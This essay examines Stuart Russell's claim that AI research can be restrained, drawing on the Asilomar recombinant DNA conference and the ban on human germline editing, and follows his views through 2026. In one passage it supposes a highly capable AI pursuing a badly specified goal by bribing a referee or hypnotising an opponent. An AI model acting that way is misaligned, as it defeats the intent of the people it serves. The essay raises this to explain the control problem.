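# Can AI research be restrained? Stuart Russell's argument from Asilomar and germline editing

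## Russell's reply to the claim that research cannot be controlled

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that humans could lose control of AI if researchers keep building it as they do now. On pages 154 to 156, he answers people who dismiss this worry because they think nobody can control research.

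Russell replies with examples from biology. In the 1970s biologists halted some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA, which is made in the laboratory by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists and governments have also held back from germline editing, which makes heritable changes to the human genome. Russell takes this history as evidence that people can leave a promising line of research alone, but he calls the lesson for AI "mixed", a qualification that others often omit when they repeat the argument.

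A moratorium is an agreed, temporary halt to a defined class of experiments. At the Asilomar conference, held in California in February 1975, biologists discussed how recombinant DNA work could safely resume. Self-restraint means limits that researchers place on their own work, not limits set by funders or the law. General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks, unlike a system that only plays chess. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, told a US Senate hearing that building general-purpose AI is the field's stated goal. Superintelligent AI would exceed human ability.

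### The claim at its strongest

A government that wanted to stop research towards superintelligent AI would have to restrain a great many researchers in universities, companies and state laboratories across dozens of countries. It could not lock away only the dangerous knowledge, because the mathematics behind a dangerous system is also used to translate text and read medical scans. A company or country that stopped would lose the lead to a rival that continued. A ban that had some effect might also push the work into secret laboratories or lax jurisdictions, where safety researchers could not see it. If so, a partly successful ban could be worse than no ban.

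Russell calls the claim a common answer but attributes it to nobody, though he does name defenders of parts of it. On page 158 he quotes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which warned that a fearful society could slow AI's development or "drive it underground" and so impede work on safety. According to Russell, Robert Atkinson, director of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar argument in a 2015 debate.

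The argument from rivalry came up in 2023, after more than 1,000 technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Fortune (2023) reported that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter "foolish", and that Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's MI6, warned of dependence on China. NATO's David van Weel wanted regulation quickly, but he said that rules designed for AI as it stood would be obsolete in two years.

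The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes from AI, makes the milder claim that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes a delay until 2040. So "you can't control research" may mean that nobody can stop a field for good, or that nobody can even slow one. Evidence that a field can be slowed does not show that it can be stopped for good.

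### Russell's answer, step by step

Russell first says he thinks the claim arises because researchers who hear about a risk assume that someone wants to ban their work. He calls this a mental leap and draws a comparison with nuclear engineering. Someone who worries that a reactor's containment might fail wants more work on containment and does not object to nuclear physics.

That complaint was fair in 2019, but a researcher who hears talk of a ban today may be right. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public backing.

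Russell next argues that whether concern about risk implies limits on research depends on which problem one sets out to solve. He calls the question of whether humans can keep control in a world with machines more intelligent than they are the gorilla problem, because gorillas now live at the mercy of a more intelligent species. He agrees that preventing superintelligent machines from existing would take "some kind of constraints on AI research".

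The King Midas problem is the narrower one of a machine pursuing a badly specified objective exactly as given. Midas asked the gods to turn everything he touched into gold, got what he asked for, and died in misery and starvation. Russell retold the story to Woodson (2020), of the Carnegie Council, to explain what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people put an objective into a machine and the machine optimises it. He said the model has worked tolerably because the machines have mostly been in laboratories and mostly been stupid. A chess program does not try to win by bribing the referee or hypnotising its opponent, but a much more capable program with no goal except winning might.

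Russell argues that solving the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because nobody needs to prevent or defeat a machine that never comes into conflict with humans. People who discuss the King Midas problem therefore generally ask for attention to bad design rather than for less research.

This step matters more than the biology does, because if it works there is little reason to consider banning research. But it depends on two conditions that Russell does not state there. Someone has to solve the King Midas problem before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, and everyone who builds such machines has to adopt the solution. If one developer keeps to the standard model, that developer's machine would still be dangerous, and somebody must have the power to intervene. Solving the problem may therefore make a general ban unnecessary, but it does not remove the need for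 some control over what people build.

Russell then turns to "a very interesting historical precedent for cutting off research". In the early 1970s, he writes, biologists feared that recombinant DNA methods might endanger human health and the global ecosystem. Two meetings at Asilomar, in 1973 and 1975, led to a moratorium and then to guidelines that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment and ruled out some classes of experiment. (The moratorium predates the second meeting. The Berg committee, a group at the US National Academy of Sciences, called for it in July 1974.) The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds nearly all basic medical research in the United States, then began to set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which helped turn the Asilomar recommendations into NIH guidelines. By Russell's account, the guidelines have since 2000 barred funding approval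 for any protocol that alters the human germline, and more than fifty countries have since banned such changes by law.

Russell tells the meetings, the committee and the germline ban as one continuous story, but its two halves support different claims. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA work under the guidelines, so that episode shows research being delayed and then regulated. The claim that people can decline to pursue a promising field at all rests on germline editing. Russell reports near-complete success there "up to now", despite He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos, at least two of which had led to live births. Russell says the ban had not driven the work underground or into unregulated countries, as some had feared.

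Russell then takes back much of this argument, saying that germline editing has several characteristics that general-purpose AI lacks. It is easy to identify, it is one specific use of a more general body of knowledge about genetics, and it requires specialised equipment and real human beings to experiment on. It also belongs to reproductive medicine, which regulators already watched closely.

He does not explain why they matter, but the reasons are easy to infer. If a forbidden act is easy to identify, an inspector can tell whether someone has committed it. If it is one use among many, a ban leaves the rest of genetics free, so few geneticists have reason to oppose it. An experiment that needs patients and a clinic involves other people, any of whom may disclose it. Where regulators already oversee a field, a legislature can add a prohibition to their duties without creating a new inspectorate.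 Russell closes by saying that, as of 2019, nobody had "come up with any plausible form" for a regulation to curtail AI research.

### What the counterexample proves

Taken literally, "you can't control research" applies to all research, so one field in which people held back is enough to refute it. If Russell's account of germline editing is right, it refutes that claim and weakens the general claim that bans merely push work out of sight.

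This shows that restraint is possible, but it would show that restraint is feasible for AI only if AI resembled germline editing in the respects that made the ban hold. Russell's list of differences amounts to a denial that it does. Anyone who cites these pages as proof that governments could halt AI research has therefore misread them, though the pages do not prove that governments could not. The characteristics he lists made restraint easier in one case, and he never argues that a ban must have all of them, or that AI could not have others that would make a ban work.

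Russell also says very little in this passage about competition, the part of the opposing claim that people press hardest today. He mentions that a banned experiment might move to a country with no regulation, but he does not discuss a company that would lose its investors if it stopped, or a state that would fear for its security. Germline editing is not an obvious test of restraint under that kind of pressure, so even a perfect record there would leave the argument from competition mostly unanswered.

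In October 2019, Russell adapted the same chapter for the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He kept the comparisons with nuclear safety but left out the precedent of Asilomar and germline editing.

### How Russell's position has moved

In 2014, five years before the book, Russell held something close to the view he later answered. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on the website Edge. Lanier thought it would be ridiculous to tell people not to study deep learning, and saw the danger in devices that act on the physical world, such as cheap assassination drones, whatever software ran them. Russell took the risk from AI itself far more seriously, but he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. Such regulation seemed to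 him "both infeasible and misdirected" given the potential benefits. Instead, he wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary from a Cambridge research centre that he advised, records his comparison with fusion researchers, who treat containment as part of their own subject.

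Russell remained wary of early regulation for some years. In the book he recalls a 2016 meeting at Downing Street with advisers to the British prime minister, who feared that AI would be regulated too soon and too tightly, as they thought genetically modified crops had been in Europe. He granted that their concerns had "some validity".

Russell did campaign for a ban on one application, autonomous weapons, and ran into the problem of rivals. He told Woodson in 2020 that the talks in Geneva work by consensus, and that the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia all opposed a treaty.

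In 2023 Russell signed the pause letter. Some people said that it banned AI research, but he told Robin Pomeroy, host of the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, that they had misunderstood it. The letter called for a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" while regulation caught up. The distinction is real, since most AI research has nothing to do with training the next and largest model. But it is smaller than he made it sound, because the moratorium biologists agreed to in 1974 was very nearly the same thing, a temporary halt to a defined class of development.

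In the interview, Russell also took the stricter position that companies should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as intelligent as humans, unless they already know how to keep control of it. He called going ahead without that knowledge "completely irresponsible". In 2019 he had used nuclear containment to represent a problem that deserved more effort. Now he likened AI developers to an industry that cannot work out containment and decides to generate electricity from uncontained explosions.

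Russell was also impatient with the fatalism behind the claim that research cannot be controlled. He said technology companies had repeated for decades that regulation kills innovation, until governments felt powerless, even though people board aircraft because they trust a heavily regulated industry. When Pomeroy asked what he was advising policymakers to do, Russell said he was not yet ready to name five rules, but suggested they start by banning machines from impersonating humans.

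Russell (2023) went further in his written testimony to the Senate in July 2023. He warned that success in creating AGI could bring catastrophic risks, up to human extinction, and asked for a regulatory framework that could adapt as the risks grow. It would set basic safety requirements and remove systems that violated them from the market. This partly avoids the problem he raised in 2019, because inspectors do not have to recognise forbidden research. The requirements apply to the finished system and affect research only indirectly, by making it unprofitable to develop a system that cannot meet them. They do not protect against a system that causes harm before anyone sells it.

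In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (January 2026), Russell appears to be explaining the 2025 call for a prohibition. He says AGI may be built only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Companies would have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, so part of the 2019 difficulty about what form a rule should take remains.

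Most of what Russell has said this year concerns the race between companies. In February he told NDTV that the heads of leading AI companies say in private that they wish they could stop. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported the same month his view that they want to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally. By the middle of the year, in an interview quoted at length in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he was calling their situation a prisoner's dilemma. If a chief executive held back the next system until someone solved the control problem, he said, the company would go out of business, the investors would fire the chief executive, and no good would come of it. According to Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they would stop if everyone else did. He reads such remarks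 as a signal to government to broker an agreement or impose control. He says one chief executive, whom he does not name, expects government to do neither before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell is the only source for the private conversations. Still, he now accepts the central premise of the people he was answering in 2019, that no one can stop alone, but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

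Russell has not given up on the King Midas problem. In October InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported his comments on OpenAI's decision to withhold a model over doubts about its goals. He said that perfect alignment is unattainable and that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because it suggests that engineers could fix a machine's goals once and then leave it to run. But his sense of how much time is left has changed. In the interview that Gardels quotes, Russell describes a threshold that comes before any loss of control, when the time left is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe that the world has already passed it. If they are right, a solution to the King Midas problem will come too late unless somebody slows AI research, so Russell's own plan would have to include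 the constraints on research that he hoped to avoid in 2019.

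## What the 1975 Asilomar conference did and how historians judge it

Russell's first precedent goes back to an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University planned in 1971 but never finished. Berg, a biochemist, wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. Janet Mertz, his graduate student, planned to copy the joined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After she described the plan on a summer course that June, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that such a bacterium might spread genes from a tumour virus among people.

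Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first. His group made the joined molecule in October, but nobody put it into a living cell, and by winter Berg had suspended the work. Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, changed her topic.

Berg lost the first claim to gene cloning because he stopped. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, a geneticist down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied joined DNA in *E. coli*, using antibiotic-resistance genes. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to do the same with frog DNA. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was upset to have lost the claim. Yi thinks Berg's pause gave these rivals their chance, though they did avoid tumour viruses.

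### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA," according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), the fullest account by an official involved. Fredrickson ran the NIH from 1975. The morning after Boyer's announcement, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter that *Science* published in September.

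The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July they called on scientists throughout the world to defer two classes of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their strains did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria) or to other viral DNA.

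The moratorium did not cover the whole field. For other work that put animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only that researchers weigh each experiment carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975 that could end the moratorium.

### Four days in February

The organisers, again led by Berg, brought 155 people to Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the media. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, warned in his opening talk that if the participants could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

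The participants struggled to agree. On the second day a working group presented a long scheme of restrictions on work with plasmids. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that it would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, made the group's members admit how little experience they had with organisms that cause epidemics. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had helped launch the moratorium but now wanted to end it without the restrictions in the plasmid report. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought his own working group was too lax and wrote a minority report alone. He wanted work with animal-virus DNA to wait for safer carriers.

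On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what could happen to scientists whose experiments injured someone. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked for a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. When Berg put the whole statement to a show of hands just before lunch, four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Lederberg. Cohen also voted against it, protesting that he could not support wording he had not seen.

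### How containment worked

The conference's final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), was published that June. It rests on the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory. The lowest of its four levels required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. Biological containment uses bacteria, and carriers for the new DNA, that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Each type could partly replace the other, so a researcher using a well-tested, weakened bacterium might need less physical containment.

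The organisers thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to hide viruses able to infect humans, so they asked anyone copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria to work at the "moderate risk" level. This required gloves, safety cabinets and air pressure kept low so that air flowed into the room. The bacteria and carriers also had to be proven unable to grow well outside the lab. A researcher using frog DNA could work at the "low risk" level, with the safest bacteria then available and a ban on pipetting by mouth. Researchers who had fully characterised the monkey DNA could reduce the precautions.

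The organisers admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They also wanted to postpone some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes.

The RAC met the day after the conference closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson dates their first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, after participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth had dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. The guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research by 2015, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.

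### Russell's summary against the record

Russell describes the guidelines accurately but gets the order of events wrong. The 1975 conference ended a moratorium that was already seven months old. The January 1973 meeting dealt with the hazards of tumour viruses. Yi traces that meeting to the alarm over Mertz's plan, but according to Fredrickson its published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments. Russell also says the RAC was created after the conference, but NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* dates its creation to 7 October 1974, more than four months earlier.

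Russell's error about the RAC's date is minor, but the timing of the moratorium matters to his argument. A small committee stopped a few kinds of experiment because nobody knew the dangers, and a larger meeting later let most of them resume, though scientists still knew little about the dangers. Asilomar is therefore not a precedent for scientists weighing the dangers of research and then giving it up. It is much easier to ask an ambitious researcher to wait seven months for a meeting than to abandon a line of work for good.

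### The case that it worked

Even so, a worldwide halt with no means of enforcement is unusual. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no group of scientists had before chosen to suspend its own work in a new field. Grace found that everyone observed the halt, including people who disagreed with it. Some gave up work already under way. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, wrote to the committee that he would stop experiments he was running.

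After the halt ended, much of the restraint came from the NIH, which made following its guidelines a condition of funding. It also required each funded institution to set up a biosafety committee, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but did so anyway, according to Grace more rigorously than most universities. Berg later reported that in 33 years the research had produced no known public health incident.

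Compliance was good but not perfect. Yi describes a breach at UCSF during the race to clone the insulin gene. A researcher used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently thinking he had permission, and the university investigated only after rumours spread in 1977.

The safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the dangers the biologists feared seem to have been almost non-existent. Some people suspected this at the time. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence at Asilomar that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would work against recombinant organisms. Biologists have since learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, and they still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975.

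Fredrickson thinks a fair judge must ignore the later absence of harm, since nobody at the conference could have known of it. Grace defends the biologists on similar grounds, arguing that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Both points are sound, but they also undermine the best-known argument in the conference's favour, since 33 years without harm are no more proof that the guidelines protected anyone than that the biologists overreacted.

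### What historians object to

Historians mostly complain about what the conference left out and who made the decisions. According to the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* is a standard history, Baltimore told the opening session to leave aside both human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. That left the safety of laboratory work, and Krimsky complained that even that discussion covered only experiments that scientists wanted to do at the time. In a passage that Grace quotes, he writes that such a focus "takes no cognizance of commercial ventures" or of other possible misuses.

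The conference deliberately set aside human genetic engineering, which also undermines Russell's account of a continuous path from Asilomar to the germline ban. The RAC did become involved with the subject later.

Baltimore and Berg have both defended the narrow agenda, arguing that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions and that the same format would fail on a subject such as stem cells, where people disagree about values. They are probably right that a debate about eugenics would not have produced a consensus in four days. That explains why the organisers excluded eugenics, but not who should have dealt with it. Military uses did have another forum, the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

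The choice of participants raised a related complaint. Berg had the final say on invitations, and one criterion was that a person was doing recombinant DNA research or thinking of doing it. So the people who best understood the work also stood to gain most if it resumed. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it. Science for the People, an activist group that Signer belonged to, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone and asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

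Yi counts Krimsky and the historians of science Charles Weiner and J. Benjamin Hurlbut among the critics who find the conference's approach to risk too technocratic, meaning that it left out moral and social questions. Weiner expressed his doubt in the title of a 1999 article, *Is self-regulation enough today?*

Commercial interests were closer to the conference than most participants knew. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic cloning technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the call for the moratorium then in effect. Berg knew about the application before the conference. Yi cites another historian, Matthew Cobb, who argues that Berg feared publicity about it would derail the talks on safety. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH issued its guidelines.

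Critics also suspect that the scientists regulated themselves to stop anyone else from regulating them, and there is good evidence for this motive. Lederberg voiced it from the floor, and the lawyers' session strengthened it. Krimsky suggests that the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length because visible disagreement might have prompted outsiders to take control. The historian Susan Wright follows the politics through the rest of the decade in *Molecular Politics* (1994), which treats biomedical research as an "affected industry" and includes a chapter on "derailing legislation" in 1977 and 1978. She also sorted the objections people raised at a 1976 NIH hearing on the draft guidelines. Some feared that experiments would multiply before anyone understood the risks, others that privately funded work would escape the rules, and a third group wanted more public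 representation. The NIH then published guidelines much as the scientific experts had recommended.

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, though it is hard to say how much Asilomar had to do with that. Berg thought people lost interest in a ban when they saw the commercial prospects. Scientists did not keep control everywhere. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. According to the MIT STS Program's *New article by Prof Robin Scheffler*, Scheffler regards such local rules around Boston, now home to the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, as an overlooked legacy of the conference.

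### Would it have stopped a real danger?

Grace judges that the conference met its immediate aims: the moratorium held, the meeting produced recommendations, and the NIH adopted them. The conference also improved safety habits in laboratories when many newcomers to the field had little training in handling microbes. Its ultimate aim was to prevent a disaster. There was probably no disaster to prevent, so Grace asks what would have happened if there had been one.

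If the research had been very dangerous but had looked no worse to the biologists than it did, Grace thinks their precautions would have helped somewhat. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, and the value of partial containment depends on what escapes. If organisms escaped about once a month and the guidelines halved that rate, a mild organism would cause half as many stomach upsets. With an organism that could destroy civilisation, the same guidelines would delay the disaster by about a month.

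If the evidence had looked much worse, the biologists could have moved many experiments into stricter categories, and they had already shown that they would defer a few entirely. Grace doubts that they would have closed a large part of their field without strong proof of danger. Many wanted to get on with their experiments, some thought nobody should ever constrain science, and several leading figures admitted that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

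The main limit of Asilomar as a precedent is that its participants never had to choose between continuing their research and protecting the public, because they believed containment would let them do both.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Los Angeles Review of Books). Campos told the audience that the organisers had chosen them partly to grapple with criticisms of the 1975 meeting (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine). One subject was "mirror life", hypothetical microbes against which humans might have no defence. Campos called the original conference a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways (interview with Connecticut Public, 2025).

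Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in the model of scientific self-regulation that people took from it than in any specific rule. In that model, scientists earn the public's trust by governing themselves. The history only partly fits the model. Scientists restrained themselves for seven months, under a moratorium they had designed to be temporary. After that, the precautions lasted largely because the NIH could refuse to fund laboratories that ignored them.

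## Whether the restraint on human germline editing has held

Germline editing is the stronger of Russell's two precedents, because the people who held back did not resume after seven months. In 2019 Russell called the consensus against altering the human germline "almost completely successful". Checking this requires distinguishing research from reproduction. Some laboratories edit human embryos to study them and never implant them. Most countries with a policy forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and as far as anyone knows only He Jiankui has done so.

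### Who enforces the restraint

Russell dates the American rule to 2000, but *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces it to 1 April 1985. During a lunch break that day, three members of an RAC working group, on which Walters also sat, drafted a statement that the committee would not "at present" consider germline proposals. The RAC approved a revised version in May, and the policy stayed the same until the committee's role ended in 2019, the year Russell's book came out. The rule bound only scientists with NIH funding; privately funded scientists could ask the RAC for a review but did not have to.

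Congress has closed much of that gap with riders, short provisions attached to annual spending bills. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Since 2016, another rider has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from acknowledging applications for trials that would produce heritable changes. No such trial can legally begin without the FDA, so this rider also blocks privately funded trials as long as Congress renews it. Hurlbut, the historian of science, told the magazine Undark that the rider has "held a line" while people discuss whether the ban should be permanent.

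Patent holders also restrict germline editing through their licences. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, two newer methods that change DNA without cutting both strands, but prohibits any use on the human germline.

Russell's figure of more than fifty countries is supported for prohibitions on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but not for prohibitions on laboratory research. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, report that 70 of those 96 have clear policies against such pregnancies and none allows them. The Center for Genetics and Society,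 in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, reports that only 23 countries prohibit laboratory research, four of them with exceptions, while 11 permit it and 56 have no policy. The survey also counted guidelines and codes, so it does not confirm Russell's statement that more than fifty countries have banned germline changes by law.

China's 2003 guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they were not law and specified no criminal charge or sentence.

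### The summits and the births

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists from the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The organisers declared that any clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use. They wanted to revisit the question regularly, so they were asking for a conditional delay rather than a permanent ban.

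Expert opinion soon became more favourable. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that trials might be permissible after much more research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, went further in 2018 and said it could imagine circumstances in which countries should permit germline editing.

The second summit met in Hong Kong that November. David Baltimore, who had helped run the 1975 Asilomar conference, chaired the organising committee, and the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge was a member. They had invited He to speak without knowing about his experiment. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall arriving to the news that He had edited embryos that became twin girls, born the month before. He had altered the CCR5 gene in the hope of making the girls resistant to HIV, which their father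 carried. After He's talk, Baltimore told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

Interest in clinical trials continued at the summit despite the births. In his summit talk, *Genome editing*, Daley argued that a first misstep was no reason to stop planning a responsible route to the clinic. He also placed the summit in a tradition of self-regulation going back to Asilomar. In their closing statement, the organisers repeated that clinical use was irresponsible for now, but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials.

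Other scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, wanted a firmer commitment and called for a moratorium in *Nature* in March 2019. They asked governments to "voluntarily commit" to approving no clinical use unless certain conditions were met (quoted in BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*). Each country would have kept the right to decide for itself.

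In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later China made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right. When the third summit met in London in 2023, its organisers said heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

### Failure or enforcement

One can read the He case as proof that the restraint failed. Nobody stopped him before the girls were born. Zou and colleagues write that his institution's ethics committee did not follow the regulations, and the summit organisers, who knew the field as well as anyone, found out too late to intervene. Greely (2019) explains that scientists seldom report one another because they fear being called a "snitch", work under strict conventions of confidentiality, and would almost certainly lose the colleague's goodwill. A prison sentence cannot undo the edits, which the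 girls may pass on to any children they have.

The case is also hard to reconcile with Russell's remark that the ban had not driven the work underground, because the one known violation took place in secret.

On the other reading, a ban succeeds if violations are rare and the authorities punish them. He Jiankui went to prison 13 months after his announcement, and China then closed the gap in its law. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness but has not gone ahead, because the Russian authorities have not approved it. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts when they wrote. The threat of punishment may still be deterring scientists. In a column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston reporter describes hearing from scientists who privately favour editing embryos but are too timid to say so publicly. The reporter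 assumes that they have He's imprisonment in mind.

The second reading fits the years after 2018 better, but on that reading governments deserve the credit. The scientists' own statements failed the first time someone was determined to ignore them, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge are "reluctant to credit" those statements for the restraint since then. They add that scientists cannot monitor the whole world. A clinic that edited an embryo and kept it secret might escape notice for years, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that there have been none.

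### The companies of 2025 and 2026

For several years after He Jiankui's trial, hardly anyone tested the ban. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years researching embryo editing, told Undark he had seen no sign that people wanted to use it clinically until 2025, when several companies appeared at once.

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. It aimed to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*. The company closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and she started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing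 embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin Genomics was testing its technology in cells that September.

A rival called Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and its team includes one of the inventors of prime editing. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, reportedly hopes to edit embryos too, and promotes genetic technology as a way to spread "smart genes".

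Some of these people are looking for ways around the American ban. Preventive has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Undark cites. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has suggested running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States, but Tie has pointed to a possible way past the federal ban there, through state "Right to Try" laws that give some patients access to unapproved treatments (the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). The feared move to unregulated countries apparently still has not happened, but companies now discuss it openly.

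The technique is also improving. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University described an "efficient and precise" way to use base editing on human embryos. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) reports that it avoided the chromosomal damage that earlier methods caused. But *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that base editing "fixes some mutations and creates others", in a headline that the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) lists among its press coverage. The Columbia team started no pregnancies, so the study did not breach the ban on pregnancies from edited embryos, which has held.

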